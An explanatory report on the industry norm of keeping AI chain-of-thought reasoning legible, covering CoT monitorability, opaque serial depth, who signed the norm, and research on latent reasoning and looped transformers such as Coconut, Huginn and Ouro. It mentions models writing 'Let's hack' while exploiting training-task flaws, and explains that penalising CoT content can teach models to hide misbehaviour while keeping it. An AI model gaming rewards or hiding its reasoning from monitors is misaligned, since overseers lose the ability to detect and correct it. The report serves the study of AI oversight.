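# Open-weight developers, academic research and the norm of legible AI reasoning

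## What is the norm of legible reasoning, and whom does it bind?

The norm of legible reasoning is a voluntary expectation among companies that build large language models. Developers are expected to avoid choices that make a model's reasoning unreadable, or at least to weigh and disclose such choices. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) set out the version that later documents cite. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are large AI companies, turned it into a short list of recommended practices. The most important companies here are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable models at a given time and are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

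The norm concerns the chain of thought (CoT), the running account of its work that a modern reasoning model produces before it answers or acts. A person or a second model can read this account to look for mistakes or misbehaviour, a practice called CoT monitoring. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can tell what the model is doing from its reasoning and actions. Some misbehaviour is easy to spot in the CoT. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" as they exploited flaws in their training tasks. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors with the CoT outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the gain over watching actions and outputs alone can be large.

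### Why long reasoning passes through text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers. One pass through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

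Nearly all frontier models use the transformer architecture. Each layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, so information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, but not back down. A result that appears in the top layer can reach the bottom layer only through a token that the model emits and then takes in as input.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer of a model can carry out one step of a calculation. A model with 60 layers can then do only 60 successive steps in one pass. To solve a problem of 600 steps, each dependent on the one before, it has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. A longer prompt does not help, because it adds work that the layers do in parallel without increasing the number of steps the model can do in sequence. Korbak and colleagues call this use of the text working memory, and conclude that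 a transformer must use its chain of thought (CoT) on sufficiently hard tasks.

The other half of their argument, that people can understand the text, is weaker. Although information must pass through the text, a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly do not, because they learned language from human writing and keep using words roughly as people do. This habit comes from training, and more training could weaken it. Korbak and colleagues also concede that a CoT may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. On easy tasks, a monitor depends on a model's tendency to think out loud even when it doesn't have to.

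Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass, but *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) treats the bound it examines only as an explanation of the mechanism, because the bound applies at text lengths far beyond what any real model processes. Researchers therefore need to measure how much a given model can do without writing anything down (its no-CoT capability). As that capability grows, the argument from necessity covers fewer tasks.

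### Measuring the reasoning that stays hidden

The argument also depends on the architecture. In latent reasoning, a model carries out a multi-step computation in its internal numerical states without writing the steps out as text. One method feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input, in place of a token. Another, the looped transformer, also called recurrent depth, runs the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Some writers call internal states that a model passes back to itself in place of words "neuralese".

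Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a way to compare such designs. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent computing steps that a model can take without passing through readable text. Counting layers will not do as a measure, since nobody agrees on what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, instead borrow from complexity theory and treat the network as a circuit of very simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For a network that computes a function *f* and has *S* parameters,

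Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of size polynomial in *S* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of the length of *P*).

A function's depth is the length of the longest path through a circuit that computes it, using whichever reasonably sized circuit makes that length smallest. Circuit size is limited because a gigantic lookup table could make any function look shallow. For a language model, the count restarts at every readable point, which in an ordinary transformer means at every token.

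The true minimum is generally too hard to find, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds by writing down one circuit and measuring it. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps, because pairs can be added in parallel. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output takes 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, at their maximum text length, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

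The bound's growth with the length of the text is more informative than the totals. For the largest Gemma 3 model the bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 steps, less than a fifth of one per cent. In a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next, the bound grows in proportion to *T*. If the chain of thought consists of unreadable states, a hidden computation can go from the last layer back to the first and through all the layers again at every token. A model that keeps an unreadable memory between sessions has no bound.

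The norm needs a rule for what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) offers a permissive one. An output counts if the model first learned to produce it from human-understandable material, if the developer has not added new kinds of symbol or vector to it, and if nobody has retrained the model to use the tokens as a code for some other type of data. Anyone who has the model's design and training recipe can apply the rule before training starts. The paper also measures opaque serial depth in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run, inspect and modify them. Depth in these models mostly followed the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, but latent-reasoning designs could raise it substantially.

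This rule is convenient, but ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the score under it, even where the training leaves the text illegible in practice. A low depth means that long reasoning has to go through the text, but a reader may not be able to follow it.

### Three demands that people run together

Talk of "preserving the chain of thought" usually mixes three demands: that developers not train on the chain of thought, that they measure and report monitorability, and that they weigh how a new architecture would affect it.

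A developer who penalises bad content in the CoT may teach the model to leave out the content but keep the behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief that shares its title with the earlier paper, recommends that developers prefer, "all else equal", not to train CoTs to "look nice". The Forum also declines to recommend that companies show raw CoTs to the public, because a public audience would create pressure to tidy them. Korbak and colleagues list direct supervision of the CoT among the dangers, but they say a developer could be justified in accepting a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning dramatically improved a model's alignment.

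The two documents make similar recommendations on measurement. Korbak and colleagues want developers to build standard evaluations and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the reports companies release with their models. They also want developers to use the scores when making decisions. For example, a lab might return to an earlier checkpoint if its model becomes less monitorable during training. The Forum asks for much the same, with reporting "as appropriate".

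Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks a monitorable CoT, and to document the decision if they deploy the model. The Forum goes further and states a preference for architectures that need a CoT for serial reasoning, until interpretability, the study of a model's internal states, can provide similar insight. Google DeepMind has tried out one way to weigh an architecture. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examined a text diffusion model, which revises its output over several steps rather than simply adding one token at a time. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that their team hoped the exercise would set a standard practice. Others, including Redwood Research in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), want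 companies to openly share evidence on how architecture affects monitorability.

A developer can satisfy any one of these demands and fail the others. For example, a company could build an ordinary transformer but train its CoT to look tidy. Another could adopt a looped design but leave its CoT alone and publish every score. The spread of a latent-reasoning method therefore affects the demand about architecture directly and the other two only indirectly.

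The norm is worded softly throughout, which makes a breach hard to identify. The Forum describes several of its recommendations as just one of many considerations, and says the others may override them. Korbak and colleagues warn that firm commitments to protect the CoT in its current form could get in the way of better safety methods. A lab that adopts an opaque architecture after careful thought, and says so in the system card, has arguably done what Korbak and colleagues asked, even though it went against the Forum's stated preference.

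Safety researchers still disagree about whether a firmer version of the norm should regulate outcomes or architecture, and neither approach has a track record. An online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, opens with a proposal to regulate outcomes. Labs would agree to use internally only models that cannot complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching them, whether the monitor relies on text or on interpretability. A critic replies that the argument over test results would come after the lab had paid for the training run, when everyone involved has reasons to release the model, and that a rule about architecture avoids this. The proposer thinks a project is easier to stop once there is evidence of harm. The critic answers that the harm might show only over several generations of models, by which time a lab could be too committed to change course.

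### Who signed, and who is missing

The 2025 paper lists 41 authors. Eleven were affiliated with Google DeepMind, six with OpenAI and five with Anthropic, so the three leading labs accounted for just over half. Six more came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Meta, Amazon, Scale AI and the start-up Magic had one author each, and most of the rest worked at non-profit safety organisations. The paper presents the views of individuals and does not commit their employers to anything, although the OpenAI authors include senior figures such as Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki.

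No author listed an affiliation with a Chinese developer, a conspicuous gap because Korbak and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 and the Qwen3 models, both Chinese and open-weight, among their examples of reasoning models. xAI is represented only indirectly, through Dan Hendrycks, who signed for the Center for AI Safety and also advises xAI on safety (Fortune, 2025). Universities are represented by Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Owain Evans, who has a Berkeley affiliation. Korbak and colleagues also single out two papers on latent reasoning, the alternative to legible reasoning, by Hao and colleagues and by Geiping and colleagues, but none of those researchers signed.

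The Frontier Model Forum's membership is even narrower. Its *Membership* page names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The most recent additions in its list of news are Amazon and Meta, in May 2024. The entry rules are designed to keep most others out. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a member must have a track record on safety and show that it has the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. A university group or a small open-weight company could not meet the resource requirement, however much it agreed with the brief.

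So the absent parties are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, smaller open-weight developers, and nearly all of the academic groups that design new architectures. Their absence from an author list is weak evidence that they oppose the norm. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (2026) asserts that Chinese companies have "much worse safety practices" than American ones and tend to release their weights, but this is a newsletter's general judgment and does not concern the chain of thought. Forum membership also does not separate closed developers from open ones, since Google is a member and publishes the open-weight Gemma models.

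### What the labs inside the circle disclose

Shah and Farquhar, who lead safety work at Google DeepMind, describe "a tentative industry consensus" on the importance of the chain of thought. They credit their own team with helping to bring it about, so they have a stake in the claim. What companies publish is better evidence of whether the consensus exists.

Davies and Guest (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They looked for access to the CoT by outside parties and for four indicators:

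- naturalness, or whether a person can read the text;
- faithfulness, or whether the text matches the computation that the model performed;
- detection, or how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor;
- uplift, or how much better a monitor does with the CoT than with actions alone.

No company reported the full set, though each item had been reported by at least one. Davies and Bearman (2026) updated the audit that autumn under the same title. They added architectural details to the item on outside access because a model can keep a readable CoT while doing more and more of its reasoning elsewhere. In the new table, all three companies earn full marks for uplift and only partial marks for everything else, so the claim that every item is feasible to report relies on partial disclosures. The companies also define and test the same concepts differently, mostly with private evaluations, so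 outsiders cannot compare or reproduce the scores.

Disclosing that a model is less monitorable does not always stop a company from releasing it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 while reporting a substantial decrease in its monitorability, and Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to prevent such releases.

The audit covers three American companies. An open-weight developer would automatically meet part of the item on outside access, because anyone who downloads the model can read its raw chain of thought and examine its architecture. The frontier labs guard both. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share architectural information with evaluators where it is highly relevant, but has warned about leaks. However, published weights do not show whether the developer trained the model on its chain of thought.

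Davies and Bearman think that most frontier developers value monitorability, but that each may hesitate to accept the monitorability tax, meaning the added expense or lost performance, without assurance that its competitors will too. They discuss this problem only for American frontier developers. It becomes harder when the competitors include companies and research groups that never accepted the norm. If those outsiders build models that reason in hidden states, does restraint by the frontier labs still matter? And does the spread of methods for building such models remove the labs' own reasons to hold back?

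## What has academic research shown about reasoning without words?

Both kinds of latent reasoning, feeding a model's internal state back into it and looping its layers, work in small models. But in the best-known test of feeding the state back, written reasoning still did better on arithmetic, and the main experiment with dozens of loops used a model of only 3.5 billion parameters.

### A hidden state in place of a word

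In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta introduced a method called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought".

At the end of each pass, an ordinary language model turns its hidden state, the numbers its top layer produces for the latest token, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, and the next pass starts from that token's embedding, the numbers that represent it at the bottom of the model. Coconut skips picking a token and feeds the hidden state directly into the bottom layer.

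A marker after the question switches the model into this latent mode, and another marker switches it back to text. If the opening marker is at position *i*, the model's inputs are

e(*x*₁), e(*x*₂), …, e(*x*ᵢ), *h*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₊₁, …

where e(*x*) is the embedding of token *x* and *h*ᵢ is the hidden state that the model produced at position *i*. Each latent step is a full trip through the layers. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, so six latent steps plus the pass that produces the next word let a calculation run through 7 × 12 = 84 layers with no readable text in between.

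A model trained only on text has no use for such inputs, so Hao and colleagues trained theirs in stages. They started from ordinary worked examples and then removed the written steps one at a time, from the beginning, putting latent steps in their place. For a problem with three written steps, and two latent steps for each, the training examples change like this:

- Stage 0: question, step 1, step 2, step 3, answer
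- Stage 1: question, 2 latent steps, step 2, step 3, answer
- Stage 2: question, 4 latent steps, step 3, answer
- Stage 3: question, 6 latent steps, answer

Training scores the model only on the text that comes after the latent steps, not on whether each step matches the sentence it replaced. The hidden states can therefore take whatever form best helps to predict that text. Because no latent step requires choosing a single word, the training algorithm can trace an error in the answer back through every step and adjust the parameters. This is slower than ordinary training on text, because six latent steps need seven passes in sequence, whereas ordinary training processes all positions at once.

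The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and three sets of problems. GSM8k contains grade-school maths questions. ProntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles. Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to require more planning. The table gives accuracy on each set, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
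| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Staged training with pause tokens | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |
| Staged training, nothing added | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |

On maths, Coconut scored twice as high as a model that answered at once. It scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning but used a third as many tokens. On ProntoQA, Coconut and written reasoning scored about the same, with Coconut using a tenth of the tokens. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by nearly 20 points.

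Coconut's win on ProsQA was over a weak baseline, since written reasoning scored 77.5% on the test, barely better than the 76.7% scored with no reasoning. Each ProsQA problem gives a set of statements linking invented categories, and the model has to find a valid path through them. The model that wrote out its steps often made up links that weren't in the problem.

### What a hidden state can carry

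Much of the interest in latent reasoning, and much of the worry about it, comes from how much more information a hidden state can hold than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. A model would have to write more than 3,900 tokens, or several pages of text, to reach the same number of bits.

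But 65,536 bits is an upper limit, and a model may use very little of it. Later layers will respond in almost the same way to two states that differ only in their last digits. Many of the numbers rise and fall together, so they don't each add separate information. A difference between two states also carries no usable information until training has made the later layers respond to it.

The layers of an ordinary transformer already pass internal numbers forward along the text, so the token was never the only channel. Feedback adds only a route from the top of the model back to the bottom, and experiments must determine how much a model sends along it.

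### Do Coconut's latent steps do the reasoning?

Hao and colleagues think Coconut does well on ProsQA because a hidden state can keep several options open, while a written step would force the model to choose early. They made the model switch back to text after one latent step and looked at the probability it gave to each possible next concept. In one puzzle the model favoured "lempus", with a probability of 0.33, over three other candidates. After another latent step it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a branch that begins with a different candidate. They compare this to breadth-first search, in which a program explores several branches in parallel before it settles on one.

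A control experiment by Hao and colleagues weakens this explanation. They replaced the latent steps with pause tokens, identical filler symbols that give the model more positions to compute at. The model processes these positions in parallel and doesn't feed the top layer's output back to the bottom. With the same staged training, the pause version matched Coconut on both logic tests, within the reported margins of error. A version with neither latent steps nor pauses still got 95.5% on ProsQA. Most of the gain on logic therefore came from the staged training, which taught the model to solve these puzzles in an ordinary forward pass. Hao and colleagues concede that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on these two tests.

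The maths results are better evidence that the latent steps have an effect. Coconut beat the pause version by ten points on GSM8k, and its accuracy rose as Hao and colleagues increased the number of latent steps per written step from zero to one and then two. When they translated the first latent step of a maths problem into its most likely words, they often found intermediate values from the calculation. So the feedback helps with arithmetic, though less than writing out the steps does.

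When Hao and colleagues skipped the staged training and trained the model on latent steps from the start, it did no better than a model that answered immediately, and its accuracy on ProntoQA fell to 52.4%. With this method, the model needed examples of written reasoning to learn to reason silently.

CODI, a later variation on the method, trains a student model to produce the right answer while bringing its hidden states, at chosen points, close to those of a teacher that reasons in text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of how latent steps affect one another, applied CODI and Coconut to three small models: GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

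*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a trade-off that may explain why reasoning in text does better on arithmetic. Choosing a token commits the model to one path, which risks an early mistake but allows precise computation, because the model carries forward an exact "42" rather than a mixture of nearby values. The pattern in the table fits this idea, but given the pause-token results, Coconut offers little support for the other half of it, that hidden states help with search.

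### Running the same layers again

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known looped model, Huginn. The researchers worked at research institutes in Tübingen, the University of Maryland and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and they published the model with its code and training data. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers, in three groups.

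1. An opening block of two layers turns the input text into an internal representation, *e*.
2. The software fills a working state, *s*₀, with random numbers.
3. A core block of four layers takes *e* and the current state and produces a new state. It does this *r* times.
4. A closing block of two layers turns the last state into probabilities for the next token.

In symbols, with *P* for the opening block, *R* for the core, *C* for the closing block and *x* for the text,

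*e* = *P*(*x*), *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁) for *i* = 1, …, *r*, next-token probabilities = *C*(*s*ᵣ).

The core receives *e* again on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, a numerical method that needs the data at each step to keep moving toward a solution. The random start makes the core more likely to reach a similar result wherever it begins.

They also varied the loop count at random during training, so that the model would work with many different counts. The count averaged about 32, with most draws below that and a few far above it. To save memory, they traced errors back through only the last eight loops. The full run covered about 800 billion tokens on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Geiping and colleagues had enough computing time for only one run of that size.

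The number of layers that a calculation passes through before each token is

depth = 2 + 4*r* + 2.

One loop gives 8 layers, 32 loops give 132, and 64 loops give 260, all with the same number of parameters. According to Geiping and colleagues, Huginn can already be deeper at 132 layers than the largest conventional transformers.

Scores rose with the loop count. The table shows scores on three multiple-choice tests where random guessing gets 25%. The two ARC tests contain school science questions, and MMLU covers many academic subjects.

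| Loops | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

The gains shrink quickly on the easy questions and more slowly on the others. The amount of material in the prompt matters too. On ARC Challenge, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt held only the question. With one worked example it levelled off at about 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples at about 32. (The paper is inconsistent about HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Its text has performance near its peak at eight loops, but its main table has the score rising from 45% at eight loops to 65% at 32, so that result is best left aside.)

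The largest effect was on GSM8k. With one loop the model solved no problems, and with 32 loops it solved 34.8% under strict marking of the answer format. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that passed through the core only once. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 1.8% and the looped model scored 9.0%. This is good evidence that looping helps a model with a fixed number of parameters, but not that it is the best use of computing power, because the looped model ran far more layers for every token. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training it took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo-2, a conventional model with 7 billion parameters and five times as much training data, scored 61.9% on GSM8k.

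The GSM8k score also doesn't show that looping can replace written reasoning. The prompt contained eight worked examples, so the model wrote out its steps as well as looping. Geiping and colleagues present looping as an addition to written reasoning.

One of their side experiments combines the two families. Normally the working state starts from fresh random numbers at every token. When they started it from the previous token's final state instead, with no retraining, the model settled on an answer one or two loops sooner. The gain in speed is small, but the change lets the model do much more reasoning that doesn't appear in the text, because its opaque serial depth now grows with the length of the text, as in a recurrent network.

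Geiping and colleagues also plotted how the working state changes from loop to loop. It settles at a fixed point for many tokens, but for others, such as a number in a maths problem, it circles in a regular orbit, which the researchers think may help with arithmetic. The plots show that the state moves in structured ways, but a monitor could not recover the steps of an argument from them.

### Is a loop as good as a layer?

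A 32-layer model that runs its whole stack twice applies 64 layers to each token, just as an ordinary 64-layer model does. The two need similar amounts of computation and have about the same opaque serial depth. The looped model stores half as many layers, but it uses the same weights in both passes, so the layers in its second pass can't specialise.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post written after reports that OpenAI's Astra model loops its layers, uses this comparison to argue against alarm. The author sees no reason why the looped model should be harder to monitor, and guesses that it might be slightly easier, since shared weights limit what it can compute. In a reply to a reader, though, the author notes an important difference, which is that a developer can train a looped model at a low loop count and try raising the count later, whereas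 making a conventional model deeper means training a new one, which is slow and expensive.

Extra loops help as much as extra layers on some tasks but not others. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* at Google Research, one of the company laboratories that produce much of this "academic" literature. They trained small models to add lists of three-digit numbers without showing their working. A single layer got almost nothing right when used once, but looping it 12 times raised its score to 99.6% on lists of 32 numbers, against 100% for a model with 12 separate layers. On symbolic maths problems, one layer looped eight times scored 73.2%, the same as eight separate layers.

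Saunshi and colleagues then moved to ordinary language modelling, where they compared looped models with a standard 24-layer model of about a billion parameters. The looped models had 4 to 12 layers and repeated them to reach the same depth, so the 4-layer model ran its layers six times. They were worse than the standard model at predicting text and recalling facts. On reasoning tasks they came much closer, and sometimes did better, with a fraction of the parameters. That makes sense if looping adds steps of calculation but no room to store knowledge.

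Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of the loops gave about the same improvement. Going from 32 loops to 64 would help only as much as going from one to two, while requiring 32 times as much extra computation. Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can in theory reproduce *T* steps of written reasoning in *T* loops. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

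Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, found a less favorable result for models of 46 to 110 million parameters, where looping recovered only about a third of the benefit of real depth. He measured how well the models predicted text, the task on which Saunshi and colleagues found looped models weakest, so the two results are compatible.

### Why looped models break during training

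Two of Geiping and colleagues' three large runs failed. In one, the model's hidden states became nearly identical for every token in a sequence. In the other, the model learned to ignore its working state, and its predictions were equally good at 1 loop and at 32. This second model gained nothing from the state, even though it could hold 5,280 times as much information as a token. Like Huginn's, the state had 5,280 numbers per token, or 84,480 bits at 16 bits each, while a token from the 65,536-token vocabulary can carry at most 16 bits.

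The successful run needed different normalisation (rescaling the numbers between layers) and a much lower learning rate (the size of each training adjustment). Every normalisation scheme tested at small scale had worked, so those tests did not show that the choice would matter in a larger run.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, offered an explanation for the instability. They wrote each loop as

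*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *h*ₜ + *B* *e* + *R*(*h*ₜ, *e*),

where *h* is the working state, *e* is the input, *A* sets how much of the old state survives, *B* sets how strongly the input enters and *R* is everything else the layers do. Ignore *R* for a moment. If *A* enlarges some part of the state by 10% per loop, that part is 21 times as large after 32 loops. If *A* shrinks it by 10%, only about 3% of it is left. Earlier designs let training choose *A* freely or fixed it right at the border between growth and decay. In the experiments, the runs that failed had learned an *A* that didn't shrink the state.

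Parcae defines *A* so that every factor stays between 0 and 1 throughout training. Prairie and colleagues tried five learning rates. The unmodified looped design trained successfully only at the lowest, a version with extra normalisation at the lowest two, and Parcae at all five. The explanation predicted which runs would fail, even though it leaves out *R*, where most of the computation takes place.

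Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, measured how adding loops harms performance. With plain looping, the average score of their larger model (318 million parameters, 12 layers) on five tests fell from 41.7% at three loops to 37.3% at six and 24.9% at nine, where the model could no longer predict text sensibly. Their fix passes the result of the previous loop to every layer instead of only the first, which let the model train at 12 loops.

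Stability didn't bring much improvement. Fu and colleagues highlight a 14.9% gain in accuracy, but that compares their model with the plain looped one at six loops, where the plain one was already getting worse. They also tested a simpler known remedy, which adds the input back in at each loop. A model with this remedy scored 43.2% at three loops, while the new design needed nine loops to score 43.4%, though it also predicted text slightly better. At 12 loops the new design did worse than at nine.

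*DeepLoop* (2026) instead changes only scaling factors in the network. In a model with separate layers, the effects of small changes to each layer partly cancel out. In a looped model, a change to one layer takes effect each time the layer is applied, and these effects can add up. DeepLoop therefore multiplies the shortcut that carries the state past each block by √(2*N*) and the starting weights by 1/√(8*N*), where *N* is the number of blocks times the number of loops. For 12 blocks looped four times, *N* is 48, and the two factors are about 9.8 and 0.05. The tests used models the size of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

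Some looped designs are mostly stable. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compared several designs at up to 32 loops in models of 70 and 100 million parameters. In one set of experiments on a design that loops two parts of each layer separately, 11 of 80 configurations were unstable, mostly at 32 loops. But even in a stable model, extra loops can do little. *LoopFormer* (2026) found that in looped models built to stop early, the hidden states hardly changed from one loop to the next.

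### Turning up the loops after training

The most important question for safety may be whether someone can run a finished model for longer. The forum post's AI-written summary of the evidence contrasts Huginn, which runs at 64 loops, with the models of Fu and colleagues, which become unpredictable beyond the number of loops they were trained at. The summary is right about Fu and colleagues' models. Each was trained at a fixed number of loops and did best at exactly that number. The model trained at nine loops got much worse at 12.

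The contrast with Huginn is less sharp than it looks, because Huginn was trained on an average of 32 loops, not a maximum of 32 as the post says. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random, and by their formula roughly one draw in 20 exceeded 64. Running Huginn at 64 loops was therefore within its training range, although near the top of that range. An averaged version of the model did well at 64 loops, scoring 38.6% on GSM8k under strict marking.

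Kolokolov tested the effect of the training schedule. When training sometimes used a single loop, the model came to rely on the first pass, and later passes made only small corrections. When training used two, three or four loops at random, each pass kept the strength of a full layer. The model could then run at eight loops, twice its trained depth, though its prediction error rose by 0.038 nats. Kolokolov treats this as a minor increase, but it nearly erased the looped model's advantage over a plain model with the same number of parameters, which was 0.042 nats.

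Prairie and colleagues found that the gains from extra loops at test time level off. In one of their small models, prediction error fell from 3.28 at one loop to 2.97 at four, and then only to 2.95 at eight. Together, these experiments suggest that developers can train a model to work with an adjustable number of loops, but that going far past the trained range helps little and may do harm. All of the experiments used pretrained models without the heavy reinforcement learning that today's reasoning models receive. Geiping and colleagues list reinforcement learning as future work.

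### From small models to large ones

Researchers have developed parts of a recipe for scaling up looped models, which would let developers predict from small training runs how a large one will turn out. Prairie and colleagues fitted formulas for how performance changes with loops and data, and concluded that the two should increase together for a fixed amount of computation. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, outperformed a conventional transformer of the same size and reached up to 87.5% of the quality of one twice as big. *Loop-μP* (2026) proposes "a simple recipe for scaling looped Transformers", with rules for keeping the same training settings as a model grows. If such rules hold at large scale, they would address the problem Geiping and colleagues had when settings that worked in small models failed in their large one.

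Experiments have also become larger. *Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (2026) compared looped models with conventional models of 5 and 10 billion parameters, the larger of which was trained on about 500 billion tokens. The looped models had about half as many parameters and the same total depth. In that setting, looping saves memory but adds no hidden reasoning steps. Saving memory may motivate much of the recent interest in looping, and it gives developers no particular reason to increase the number of loops.

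Delay and memory use push the number of loops down. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop adds another pass through the shared layers, so the delay before each token grows in proportion. The memory needed to store results for earlier tokens normally grows in proportion too. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could overwrite and share this storage between loops without doing worse on a conversation test. That addresses the memory growth but not the delay. According to the forum post, Huginn's average of 32 loops is still the record at its scale, and the later open-weight models Ouro and Loopie use four and two loops respectively.

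Looping therefore works at small scale, and researchers have begun to work out how to build larger models that loop a few times. For dozens of loops, the main evidence is one successful run at 3.5 billion parameters, which its creators call a proof of concept. Coconut is at an earlier stage. In a 2019 model, it replaced about 25 tokens of written reasoning with six hidden steps, and it lost accuracy on the one test where the hidden steps clearly mattered. Neither line of work has yet shown a model doing in hidden steps what a current reasoning model does over thousands of written tokens.

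## Have open-weight developers in the United States and China adopted it?

Open-weight developers have released looped models, but the clear cases are all small. ByteDance and a group of universities published Ouro in October 2025. In July 2026, the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released Nanbeige4.2-3B, and a lab called IQuest Research released Loopie. Researchers at Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and other American universities worked on Ouro, but none of the three models comes from a large American AI company. The evidence on the biggest open-weight models is thinner. It suggests that the best-known ones available by mid-2026 did not loop, but it doesn't cover the newest.

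*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) is Boss Zhipin's report on its model, and *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Loopie. The table also includes Huginn, the research model by Geiping and colleagues, for comparison.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Loops | Layers run per token | Gain the developers claim |
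|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | about 32 | 132 | accuracy rises with the number of loops |
| Ouro | October 2025 | 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion | 4 | 96 and 192 | matches ordinary models two to three times its size |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July 2026 | 4 billion (3 billion without embeddings) | 2 | 44 | beats ordinary models of 9 and 12 billion parameters on agent tasks |
| Loopie (larger version) | July 2026 | 20 billion, of which each token uses 2 billion | 2 | 54 | beats an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that took as long to train |

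All of these models can write a chain of thought before they answer, and in normal use none of them replaces the words with hidden states the way Coconut does.

The number of layers a model runs per token roughly indicates how much it can work out before it has to write something down. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a conventional open-weight model from Alibaba, runs 48. Nanbeige and Loopie run about as many but store fewer. Huginn and the two Ouro models run many more.

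### What four loops did for Ouro

Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn had. They began with eight loops, but the training error kept spiking, so they cut the number to four after 3 trillion tokens. They also created the larger model at that point by duplicating the 24 layers to get 48. Later stages used better data and longer texts. The last stage used 8.3 million worked examples, mostly in maths and code, to produce "Thinking" versions that reason in writing.

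Ouro has a gate that can stop the looping early. After loop *t* the gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping there, so the chance that the model has stopped by loop *n* is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ).

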